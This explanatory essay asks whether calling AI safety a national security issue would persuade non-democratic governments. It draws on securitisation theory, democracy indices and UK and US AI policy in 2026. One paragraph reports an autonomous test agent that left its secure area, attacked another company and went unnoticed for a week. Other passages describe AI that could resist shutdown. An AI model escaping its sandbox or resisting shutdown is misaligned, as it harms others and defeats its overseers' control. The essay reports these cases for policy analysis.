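# AI Safety as National Security in Non-Democratic States

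## What does it mean to present AI safety as national security?

AI safety is the effort to prevent severe harm from artificial intelligence, whether from misuse, accidents, or systems that people can no longer correct or stop. Most of the concern is about frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Some advocates of safety rules now present AI safety to governments as a national security issue. They argue that advanced AI could endanger the country, so the state should treat it like other national threats.

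Campaigners have urged legislators in several democracies to treat AI safety as a matter of national security. It is less clear that this argument would persuade governments that do not depend on free elections. Luciana Berger, a member of the House of Lords who leads one such campaign, described Britain as "completely reliant on American and Chinese AI models", as Ahmed reported in *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (2026). If Berger is right, an argument that persuades only democracies would not persuade China, one of the two countries that supply Britain's AI models.

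### Misuse and loss of control

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks such as labour market disruption. AI safety here covers the severe cases of malicious use and malfunction.

Misuse means that a person uses an AI system to cause harm, and the standard example is building a biological weapon with a chatbot's help. AI safety in practice includes testing for this risk and adding safeguards against it. In 2025, several companies tested new models and could not rule out that the models would give novices meaningful help in developing such a weapon, so they released them with additional safeguards.

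Loss of control is harder to define. For Bengio and colleagues, it means that one or more AI systems "operate outside of anyone's control" and that regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) adopts this wording because it limits the term to catastrophes. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) applies the term both to people passively ceding control and to AI systems actively undermining it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026) sets a lower threshold, requiring only that a model depart so far from its authorised limits that its human operator can no longer prevent or constrain the results. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), Chinese writing had no established definition of the term.

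An incident from July 2026 shows how these definitions differ. OpenAI disclosed that an autonomous agent it was testing had left its secure area and attacked Hugging Face, an AI start-up. OpenAI reportedly took a week to notice that the agent had left. Hugging Face detected and contained it, so the episode falls well short of Bengio and colleagues' definition. It comes closer to IST's, because OpenAI was not constraining the agent during that week. The Singapore document, from August, still rated current systems as too weak for a real loss of control, but it took that judgement from Bengio and colleagues' February report, which predates the attack.

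### Whom the rules protect

Suppose a government is considering a rule that would require developers to test frontier models before release and prove that people can shut them down. Advocates can defend the rule by citing quite different potential victims.

They might point to the consumer or citizen whom a model defrauds, misinforms or treats unfairly. These harms usually fall under product law and civil rights, with remedies through courts and regulators. Lawyers on a UK taskforce have examined when businesses might be strictly liable for harm from AI under product liability rules, as the law firm Pinsent Masons noted in *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Safety research has been moving away from such harms. Bengio and colleagues covered bias, privacy and copyright in 2025 but dropped them from their 2026 edition to concentrate on dangers from frontier AI.

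People who present AI safety as a security issue might instead say that the threat is to humanity as a whole. The best-known example is a one-sentence 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. If everyone is in danger, no single government can deal with the threat alone, so this argument tends to support treaties.

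National security framing presents AI safety as protection of the nation, rather than of consumers, individual rights or humanity at large. For example, ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* for Canada says that protecting Canadians from superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) "must be a national security priority". This framing steers the issue towards security ministries and intelligence agencies.

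Real texts mix these appeals. The British version of ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* opens with extinction and two sentences later warns of damage to "national and global security". In a guest commentary for RUSI, a British defence think tank, a retiring member of the House of Lords likened superintelligence to nuclear war in scale, then focused on the threat to the UK's sovereignty. The emphasis varies with the speaker. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, coded 25 American texts and found that scientific and technical organisations mostly named humanity as the thing to protect, while government documents tended to name national security.

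Their coding also showed that calling AI a security issue is ambiguous, because the danger to the nation may be the AI itself or a foreign rival who has it. A 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the US president and Congress, referred to China 696 times. Military themes made up 10.67% of the coded passages in that report and regulation 3.34%. In President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, military themes made up 1.60% and regulation 20.32%. These counts measure vocabulary and are weak evidence of what the writers believed, but they are enough to distinguish the two arguments. Only the argument that AI itself is dangerous is an argument for AI safety, since the argument about a rival can just as easily support building AI faster.

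A single campaign can call for both guardrails on AI and investment in it. When asked what success would look like, Berger named formal recognition of superintelligence as a security threat, with guardrails, and serious investment in sovereign AI, meaning AI whose development, data and operation stay under national control. A government could make that investment without adopting the guardrails.

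### How an issue becomes a security issue

Political scientists have a theory of what the campaigners are attempting. In the 1990s, scholars were arguing over how far to stretch the word "security", which had mostly meant military defence. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde responded with *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998), the founding text of what became the Copenhagen School. They kept the old connection between security and survival, but they studied how people come to treat an issue as a matter of survival, a process they called securitisation.

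Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), an academic introduction to the theory, describes the process in five parts, with references to the book. A speaker, usually someone with authority, declares that something with a legitimate claim to survive, called the referent object, faces an existential threat. If an audience accepts this declaration, its acceptance justifies exceptional measures that the normal rules of politics would not allow. Without that acceptance, the speaker has made only a "securitising move".

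The theory explains what has to happen before a state acts as though superintelligent AI would be deadly, not whether it would be. Governments don't always respond most strongly to the deadliest dangers. Traffic kills far more people each year than terrorism does, yet since 2001 governments have suspended civil rights and fought wars over terrorism while leaving traffic to transport ministries.

The Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, a bill in the British parliament that ControlAI drafted, illustrates all the parts. The speaker is Alex Sobel, the Labour MP who introduced it. The referent object is the security of the United Kingdom. The threat is superintelligent AI, which Sobel described as "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres", able to seize critical infrastructure and resist attempts to shut it down. The first audience is the House of Commons. The measures would ban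 the development of superintelligent AI, monitor and restrict its precursors, and create new criminal offences that could carry prison terms.

Sobel's effort remains a securitizing move. It is a private member's bill, and Pinsent Masons points out that such bills very rarely become law without government backing.

One part of the example does not fit the theory well. A ban that parliament debates and votes on is ordinary lawmaking, however drastic its content, whereas Buzan and colleagues had in mind steps that take politics "beyond the established rules of the game". Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells offer a rough way to place such cases. They argue that making developers report on training and test results is normal politics, because the aviation and pharmaceutical industries have similar duties. A regime in which the state registers, monitors and controls every system above some level of capability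 would probably need securitisation first. Sobel's bill, with its prison terms and monitoring of precursors, is closer to that kind of regime.

Wæver, who helped develop the theory, warned that states may use securitisation to expand their own power without good cause. Others have replied that some dangers, such as climate change, are serious enough to justify it, and people who fear superintelligence could argue the same. The audience can be other political, economic or military elites rather than the voting public, so the theory can apply even where rulers face no free elections.

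### National security and regime security

Buzan and colleagues allowed for many kinds of referent object. In politics, it may be a country's sovereignty, its form of government or its ruling ideology. This matters a good deal for non-democratic states, because it allows a ruling party to replace the nation as the thing to be protected.

National security concerns the country and its people, while regime security concerns the ruling group's hold on power. Many dangers threaten both: an AI agent that shut down the electricity grid would hurt the population and weaken any government. Other dangers mainly threaten one, such as an engineered pathogen, which endangers people whoever rules them. A chatbot that accurately describes corruption among senior officials harms nobody's health or safety, though the officials may well call it a threat to the nation. Politicians in democracies are also tempted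 to make such claims, but when a government there loses office, the country continues under a new one.

Sobel's bill targets AI that could "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities". In Britain those authorities answer to courts and voters, but a one-party state could copy the clause unchanged, and it would then protect the party. The word "control" is similarly ambiguous. It can mean human control over AI, which safety researchers want, or political control, a government's power over what its people say, learn and organise.

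### Which states count as non-democratic

A non-democratic state, for present purposes, is one whose rulers cannot lose power through free and fair elections, whether or not it holds elections. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg, which draws on more than 4,200 scholars and country experts, gives this idea a scale. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, divide the world's regimes into four classes:

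- In a **closed autocracy** there are no multiparty elections for the executive, and basic conditions such as free expression and free association are missing.
- An **electoral autocracy** holds multiparty elections for the executive, but without enough freedom or fairness for them to count as democratic.
- In an **electoral democracy** those elections are free and fair, with satisfactory levels of suffrage, expression and association.
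- A **liberal democracy** adds courts and a legislature that constrain the executive, civil liberties, and equality before the law.

Both kinds of autocracy are non-democratic by the definition above. Nord and colleagues also report a Liberal Democracy Index, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the quality of elections with checks on the executive. The countries most relevant here were rated as follows at the end of 2025.

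| Country | Class | Liberal Democracy Index |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Electoral democracy | 0.69 |
| United States | Electoral democracy | 0.57 |
| Kazakhstan | Electoral autocracy | 0.13 |
| Russia | Electoral autocracy | 0.06 |
| Oman | Closed autocracy | 0.14 |
| Kuwait | Closed autocracy | 0.13 |
| Vietnam | Closed autocracy | 0.10 |
| Qatar | Closed autocracy | 0.09 |
| United Arab Emirates | Closed autocracy | 0.08 |
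| Bahrain | Closed autocracy | 0.06 |
| Saudi Arabia | Closed autocracy | 0.05 |
| China | Closed autocracy | 0.04 |

In this edition, Nord and colleagues moved the United States down from liberal democracy for the first time in over fifty years. They mark it and the United Kingdom as close enough to the boundary that either might belong in the class above.

These classes divide a continuous scale, and four of V-Dem's own principal investigators, in a commentary in the same volume, call the breakpoints "arbitrary". Nord and colleagues count 87 democracies but concede that, given measurement error, the number could be anywhere from 74 to 95. None of the non-democratic states in the table is near the border with democracy, so the basic contrast between them and democracies holds. The labels mislead more easily among the autocracies. Russia holds multiparty elections and Vietnam does not, yet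 Russia scores lower on the index. Russia also scores lower than the Emirates, though that gap is within the margin of error. An autocracy's class depends on whether it holds multiparty elections, and is a poor guide to how tightly the government controls the country.

### How to tell how far the argument has gone

Governments can easily make statements about AI without acting on them. Traction, meaning how far an argument has influenced a government, therefore needs a scale with four steps: official statements, written rules, enforcement, and sacrifices made for safety.

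ControlAI's campaign in Britain has produced official words. It began approaching parliamentarians in December 2024 and reported 125 signatures by 5 May 2026, along with two debates in the House of Lords and a proposed amendment in the Commons, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. Signatures from individual members are a weak form of official words compared with a head of government naming loss of control as a danger to the country.

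A measure counts as a written rule if it binds someone. Biden's executive order counted because it required developers of models above a set threshold to report how they trained and tested them. Sobel's bill would count if parliament passed it.

Enforcement means that an official uses the rule against someone who would rather not comply, for example by fining a laboratory for hiding a failed test or by blocking a release.

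The hardest and most telling step is for a state to give up something it wants for the sake of safety. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells recall that states dismantled their biological weapons programmes for national security reasons before they negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention. The equivalent in AI would be a government halting a training run at its leading national company while a rival country continues, or denying its own army a model that failed a safety test.

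A security ministry may stop a project with a telephone call and publish nothing. Where the press is not free, outsiders may never hear of it, so a lack of visible enforcement is weaker evidence of inaction there than it would be in Britain. Strict enforcement can also mislead if the rule has little to do with severe harm. For example, a regulator does nothing for AI safety by withdrawing a chatbot that insulted the head of state.

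## How has the argument fared in democracies?

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes in November 2023. In 2025 both governments removed "safety" from their institutes' names, but gave quite different reasons for doing so.

At the Munich Security Conference in February 2025, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, announced that the AI Safety Institute would be renamed the AI Security Institute. It would concentrate on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child abuse, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. It also gained a team on criminal misuse, shared with the Home Office. Kyle said the institute's work would not change. That was mostly true for severe risks, as its staff continued to test models for dangerous capabilities and study loss of control.

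Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, turned the American institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. He complained that censorship and regulation had for too long operated "under the guise of national security". CAISI kept the job of testing models for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, by agreement with their developers. Lutnick also told it to assess foreign AI systems and defend American companies against burdensome regulation abroad. *The moratorium fight continues*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer, reported that in the same week a Senate committee was rewriting a plan to stop the states from regulating AI for ten years. States would have had to comply to receive certain federal broadband funds. Congress never enacted the plan.

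In Britain, the new name separated severe risks from disputes over bias and speech. In Washington, the government now counted foreign AI and foreign regulators among the threats to the nation, while trying to remove domestic rules. Neither institute could stop a company from releasing a model.

### The United States in late 2026

A new model seems to have done more to change minds in the Trump administration than any campaign. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, which had unprecedented abilities in cyberattack and defence. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) dates a remarkable shift in policy to that announcement. For months before it, officials had dismissed national security risks from AI and had mostly tried to override state safety laws.

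In June Trump signed an executive order asking companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026). National security agencies could get early access to the models with the strongest cyber abilities. The scheme was voluntary and gave the government no authority to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). Officials settled the details in August but had still not published them in September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported.

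A second voluntary scheme followed that month, when SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed an accord with Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which Mascellino described in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). In December, each company agreed to form a team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a roadmap for technical controls by the end of the month, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by the end of January. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan noted in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). The Director of National Intelligence chairs the task force that negotiated the pledges, so the administration does treat AI safety as a security matter.

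Trump has rejected binding constraints. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in September that the industry should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and OpenAI's Sam Altman publicly agreed. The next day Trump blamed "negative forces" for such warnings and told reporters that "whoever wins with AI wins", according to ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). He also said that all the country needed was a "SMART PRESIDENT", according to CBS News's *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders* (2026). At a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

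This puts the federal government at the "official words" level on the scale of traction. That rating may understate the pressure on companies. Hess (2026), in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*, raised doubts about whether the review was truly voluntary. A company that wants government contracts may not feel free to refuse.

The administration does write binding rules when the danger comes from a foreign rival. Days before the Shenzhen speech, the Commerce Department issued a rule that would require American licences for supplying advanced AI chips to data centre customers in five countries, including Singapore and Brazil. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) explains that the rule aims to keep China from using such chips abroad. The rule could cost American chipmakers sales, but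 it does not require anyone to test AI models.

Three serious proposals for frontier AI are before Congress, and none has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models and would leave stronger state laws in place. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals.

| Proposal | Sponsors | Who would test models | What developers would have to meet |
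|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Reps. Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy | Government evaluators inside the companies | Government safety standards, and possibly limits on how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Schiff | Independent verification organisations | Official approval before each release |
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Rep. Trahan | Independent verification organisations | No binding federal safety standards |

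If any of the three were enacted, the United States would have written rules at the federal level. The SAFE AI Act could go further, because it would let CAISI order a company to keep the growth of its models' capabilities within set limits. If CAISI did that while Chinese laboratories carried on, the United States would be giving up speed for safety, which is the fourth step. For now, the draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

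In the United States, the states were the first to adopt written rules. California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). They did so despite the federal government's active opposition to state regulation of frontier AI, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* points out. State legislatures have little responsibility for national defence, so their laws are some evidence that a democracy can regulate frontier AI without first accepting that AI safety is a matter of national security.

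### Britain in late 2026

On 30 November Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, told a parliamentary committee that nations must rally behind the principle that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He warned that AI was approaching a tipping point at which it might improve itself without human direction and in ways people could not be sure of controlling. This is about as strong an official statement as a head of government can make.

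Burnham could rely on a letter from the AI Security Institute. Its director, Henry de Zoete, and its research director, Nate Burnikell, wrote that nobody yet knows how to make an AI model reliably do what its developers want. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes them as adding that there is no reliable evidence that current techniques can make more capable systems safe. The institute had dropped "safety" from its name, but its security mandate did not confine its researchers to misuse by criminals and foreign states. Its letter gave the prime minister an argument about loss of control, the most speculative part of AI safety.

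The speech combined two of the appeals that campaigners use. To other countries, Burnham spoke of a danger to the world. Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants its members to agree a "Manchester Compact" with four guardrails:

- People can tell when AI is going wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks.
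- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

He also said that "elected governments serving the public" must shape AI's future. The G20 includes China, Russia and Saudi Arabia, which don't have such governments.

At home, Burnham appealed to national security. A cyberattack had hit Britain's work and pensions ministry the week before, and he said there was evidence that AI had assisted it, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). He promised new duties concerning such attacks. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require essential services, data centres and managed IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours, with tougher fines for those who cut corners. By contrast, he has asked the companies that build frontier models to be transparent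 and is offering them independent evaluation by the institute, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

Britain has still only made official statements about loss of control. Its latest budget did put £500 million towards AI-powered cyber defences, testing frontier AI, and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. That is a real cost, but it doesn't require Britain to give up any AI it wants.

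### Who can object

A prime minister or president can call AI a threat to the nation in a single speech. Turning that claim into a rule takes longer in a democracy, because others can refuse to support it without losing their posts.

The FRONTIER Act is a good example. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages that would have overridden many state laws. Bullock thought the draft was the best federal framework for frontier safety yet proposed, but judged it harmful on balance because of its effect on the states. Three Republicans and three Democrats then introduced a separate FRONTIER Act in July (press release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). That version would have overridden only new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for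 frontier models, according to Policy Gradients, a newsletter that favoured the bill. Trahan's revised version would leave stronger state laws in place, and Obernolte, the lead Republican, has not formally joined it. The objectors got much of what they wanted, but the bill was delayed by months and lost its main Republican sponsor.

Delay is common. In *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Saxena (2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by September.

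Companies can press for weaker rules too. In October the news site Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating privately to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the draft was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Critics could attack the draft because a reporter had obtained it. In a country without a free press, a security ministry that wrote its rules privately with companies would not face such criticism.

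Voters have their own concerns about AI. Many Americans object to data centres because of their effects on farmland, water supplies and electricity bills, and politicians in both parties have begun to distance themselves from the projects. A poll for Transformer found that voters want the next president to back a slowdown in AI. The poll is a useful sign of pressure on candidates, but voters could just as easily support a slowdown because they fear unemployment as because they fear for the nation.

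These objectors also limit how a government can use the security argument after adopting it. Congress, for instance, rejected a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, even though supporters said the country would otherwise lose the AI race to China. The limits are weakest where the executive works through voluntary agreements, because legislators don't vote on an accord between the president and six companies, and judges have little to review in an unpublished testing framework.

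### The race with China

In democracies, people who want fewer rules for AI also invoke national security. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, said in September that AI needed "some guardrails", then added that the United States must not lose its edge over China, "because that would be a national security threat".

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025), a law professor at Peking University's School of Transnational Law, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for this belief that a country must give up safety oversight to win the AI race. Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that the race is real and asks whether deregulation would help win it. For deregulation to help, three things would have to be true.

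Abiri disputes three claims. The first is that a country can keep its lead in AI. Abiri replies that capabilities spread too fast, and cites figures showing that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months. The second is that rules slow innovation. Abiri answers that clear rules often help companies by reducing uncertainty, but acknowledges that much of the research behind this concerns environmental regulation. The third is that being ahead without safeguards makes a country safer. Abiri argues that deregulation increases the danger to every country, including the leader, from cyberattacks and mass disinformation soon, wider access to biological weapons later, and eventually AI systems that nobody can control.

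The best reply starts from Abiri's own figures. If the gap is only two percent, delay is riskier, because a delay of a few months could let China take the lead. Even a short lead could matter a great deal if AI begins to improve itself, as Burnham fears, because the country in front might then pull away. A government can also try to make its lead last by denying its rival chips, as Washington is doing.

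I think the reply works far better against some rules than others. A limit on how fast capabilities may grow, like the one in the SAFE AI Act, would slow American companies by design, so its supporters need an answer about China. A duty to report incidents takes a laboratory very little time. Politicians who cite the race against both rules apply the argument too broadly. The reply also leaves Abiri's third point mostly unanswered, because a country that wins the race with a system it cannot control has not made itself safe.

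It is harder to say how much legislation the race argument has blocked. Trump and Johnson both cite China when they resist constraints. But the Associated Press report that carried their remarks also noted that even narrow attempts at rules had failed over the years, which it attributed to reluctance in Congress to regulate technology companies at all. China may be a new justification for a reluctance that already existed. Three states also legislated despite talk of a race.

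The British version of the argument is milder. *Britain must secure greater control and leverage over AI*, a UK government press release on a speech by Technology Secretary Liz Kendall, gives national security as a reason to back British technology companies and plan for a domestic chip industry. This is the investment half of what Berger, the campaigner in the House of Lords, asked for.

### Military urgency

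Security language can also change how much danger a government will accept from its own systems. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and West (2025) use the history of nuclear engineering to make this case. A risk threshold is the level of risk above which somebody has to act. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, helped develop the idea during the Cold War. He proposed that the risk from nuclear power should never exceed the everyday risks that people normally accept, which he put at about 100 deaths a year per million people. Engineers would estimate the risk, and society, through its representatives, would decide how much was tolerable.

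Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have taken over that decision. They say these groups invoke a race with China and speculative existential risks to justify putting AI into military systems that would fail the older tests. The groups also borrow vocabulary from those tests, such as "safety case", which in engineering means a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Khlaaf and West say the AI field uses such terms so loosely that they no longer guarantee anything. On their account, the result is weaker national security, because adversaries can exploit unreliable systems inside American defences.

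Starr distinguished the risk of a single event with many deaths from the risk that any one person dies. He observed that autocracies and military organisations give too much weight to the first, to preserve the regime, while democracies consider both. Starr was an engineer and did not measure this, but his observation suggests that a democracy might neglect the risk to individuals if it lets its armed forces set the standard.

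A defence official could answer that Starr's threshold suits a power station, where people can wait for a safer design. But in a war, if an air defence system stops more missiles with AI than without it, keeping it out of service until it meets a civilian standard may lead to more deaths. Khlaaf and West reject comparisons with human performance because, they argue, AI fails in different and less predictable ways. I think the official has the better argument for a narrow system with a measured failure rate. The argument is much weaker for a general-purpose model, because the AI Security Institute's letter suggests that nobody knows the failure rate, so a commander can't weigh it.

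Khlaaf and West also describe the AI safety world as more uniform than it is. ControlAI, for example, wants to ban superintelligence, which would not speed up adoption. And in 2026 an AI company tried to keep limits on military AI while its customer pressed to loosen them.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. By January 2026 the two were disputing how the armed forces could use Claude, Anthropic's family of models. Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of people in the United States, while the Pentagon wanted to use it for all lawful purposes. When negotiations failed, the government labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricts the use of Claude by the military and by defence contractors in their work for the Pentagon.

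The government argued that the armed forces should not have to depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations. *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'* (Eastman, 2026), a post on a conservative legal blog, treats this as the central point of Pete Hegseth, who heads the Pentagon. A democratic principle supports the argument, since voters can remove a president but not the head of Anthropic. Anthropic replied that the label was arbitrary, exceeded the Pentagon's authority and violated the Constitution.

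Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal powers. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one of the designations unlawful. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, as Reuters reported in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had sufficient grounds to see a national security risk in keeping Claude in its systems. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

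The label counts as enforcement on the measure of traction, because officials used a security power against a company that resisted. But they used it because the company insisted on limits to what its AI could do, so it counts for national security and against at least one kind of AI safety. Anthropic got a public hearing and a partial victory in court, but this did not restore its work with the Pentagon, which said in September that it had stopped using the company's products. Anthropic signed Trump's accord on AI safety that same month.

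## Why would a ruler who faces no free election adopt the argument?

A British or American leader who calls AI a threat to the nation still has to win over legislators, judges and eventually voters. A ruler who faces no free election can ignore most of them and might seem to need no argument, since an order to test AI models or stop building them would be enough.

### Who has to be persuaded

Vuori (2008) extended securitisation theory to non-democratic states in *Illocutionary Logic and Strands of Securitisation*, disagreeing with critics who doubted that it applies there because a dictator has no democratic process to escape from. In *How to Do Security with Words*, Vuori (2011) applied the extended theory to four episodes in Chinese politics, from the start of the Cultural Revolution to the campaign against the Falun Gong religious movement.

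Vuori replies to the critics that no government can rule by force alone for long. Even a tyrant needs people to carry out orders, and it matters what those people believe. Using force also reduces trust in a ruler and can look like weakness. In 1989 East Germany's ruling party tried to portray demonstrators as counter-revolutionaries. Too few people accepted this, and the party had to give up power.

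Non-democratic rulers also have rules to break, though these differ from a parliament's. Vuori mentions morality and the supposed infallibility of the leadership. Suppose a leader has promised for years that AI will make the country rich. Halting a big AI project would look like admitting a mistake, but a new threat to the nation would give the leader a respectable reason to change course.

Vuori breaks a security claim into three steps. The speaker claims that something threatens the survival of something valuable, then warns of what will happen if nobody acts. The third step depends on what the speaker wants, and Vuori uses it to distinguish five "strands" of securitisation.

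| Strand | Third step | Audience | Vuori's illustration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Putting an issue on the agenda | Urge | People with the power to act | Albert Einstein and other scientists on atomic weapons, 1947 |
| Justifying future acts | Request | People who judge whether the ruler's acts are legitimate | George W. Bush on the day after the attacks of 11 September 2001 |
| Deterrence | Declare | The source of the threat | The UN Security Council on terrorism, 2001 |
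| Control | Require | People under the speaker's authority | NATO invoking its collective defence clause, 2001 |
| Justifying past acts | Explain | People who judge whether the ruler's acts were legitimate | Tony Blair on the Iraq war, 2004 |

AI researchers who warn a government about loss of control are trying to put an issue on the agenda, as the atomic scientists were. Einstein's committee claimed that atomic bombs were now cheap to make, that they would become more destructive, and that there was no military defence against them. It warned that they would destroy civilisation in a war, and urged international control. The scientists could not set policy, but they could publish their warning and hope that voters would press Washington. Researchers in a closed autocracy have to reach the leadership directly, and they need enough standing to be heard.

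A ruler who wants to justify future acts is asking others to accept them, and those others, who in a one-party state may be rival factions, can refuse. Vuori found that China's leaders disagreed in 1989 about treating the student movement as a security threat. A ruler who wanted to stop a training run at the country's leading AI company would also face factions that could object, because some of them would probably lose money or influence.

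A ruler can use the argument to control officials and companies. A party leader tells them what they must do, cites the threat as the reason, and gives them no room to refuse. A ruler can also use the argument to deter the people who pose the threat. For example, a ministry might declare the theft of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model) a crime against state security, mainly to frighten would-be thieves.

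Rulers justify force after they have used it. On 9 June 1989, days after troops crushed the protests in Beijing, Deng Xiaoping gave a speech to the martial law forces that Vuori analyses as such a justification. A government that had secretly closed an AI laboratory might justify the closure in the same way.

These strands show that outsiders can do little. A foreign campaigner for AI safety can try to put the issue on the agenda, but only someone with authority can require a company to test its models.

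Vuori also distinguishes whether leaders perceive a threat, whether they call it one, and whether they act against it. All eight combinations are possible. A ruler may call AI a threat without fearing it, or may fear it and act against it without saying so publicly. Official statements are therefore weak evidence of what a ruler believes.

A frightened ruler also has a reason to keep quiet. Vuori suggests that naming a threat nobody can repel lowers morale and makes the speaker look weak, which may have helped keep climate change and the abolition of nuclear weapons off the top of states' security agendas. Warning about loss of control of AI could have the same problem. Britain's AI Security Institute could admit that nobody yet knows how to make models reliable, and the prime minister could use its letter. A ruler who claims the right to govern because the party is competent would find that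 admission harder to make. Advocates might do better to offer a remedy along with the warning.

The theory is harder to use where politics is most closed. Vuori reports an objection from Nicole Jackson, who studied Central Asia. She argued that the leaders of Turkmenistan and Uzbekistan made rapid decisions in a constant "emergency mode", so an observer could hardly tell exceptional measures from ordinary ones. Vuori answers that security claims still help such leaders control people, even when they have nobody to persuade. That is plausible, but outsiders still cannot tell whether the claim changed the decision.

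### Beijing's use of security language

China's government has already used security arguments about AI on its own people. Zeng (2021) studied official Chinese statements in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* and concluded that the central government was turning AI into a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the general public. Zeng attributes this to old anxieties about China's technology, the regime's own security needs, and great-power rivalry.

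Beijing had to mobilise its own local governments because provinces and companies had made AI plans before the national strategy of 2017, were competing with one another for money, and had little interest in geopolitics. Beijing could order them to take AI seriously, but a story about national survival gave them a reason to work towards the same goal.

Zeng found that the language helped to convince these groups, but warned that it could push China towards an inward-looking technological nationalism and seriously harm its AI industry and its ambition to lead the field. This could happen because a company whose government describes it as a security asset will have more trouble selling abroad, hiring foreign researchers and working with foreign laboratories.

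Zeng's finding is good evidence that a non-democratic government feels the need to persuade, but weaker evidence that it would adopt AI safety. Local officials and companies had good reason to go along with a campaign to develop AI because they could expect money and approval from it, whereas a safety rule would require them to accept limits. Zeng was also writing in 2021, before chatbots made frontier AI a subject for heads of government.

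### What a small coalition wants

*The Logic of Political Survival* (2003), by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow, offers a more general account of what rulers do for their supporters. Its selectorate theory starts from the size of two groups. The selectorate is everyone with at least a nominal say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of the selectorate whose support the ruler needs to stay in power. In a democracy, the selectorate is the electorate, and the winning coalition may be close to half of it. In a one-party state or a military regime, the winning coalition may be a few hundred officials, officers and relatives.

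A ruler can reward supporters with private goods, such as contracts and well-paid posts, which go only to the coalition, or with public goods, such as clean water, which benefit everyone. If the coalition is small, private goods are the cheaper way to keep it happy, because a modest sum makes each member rich. A leader who needs the support of millions of voters does better with public goods, because the same sum divided among them would be worth almost nothing to each.

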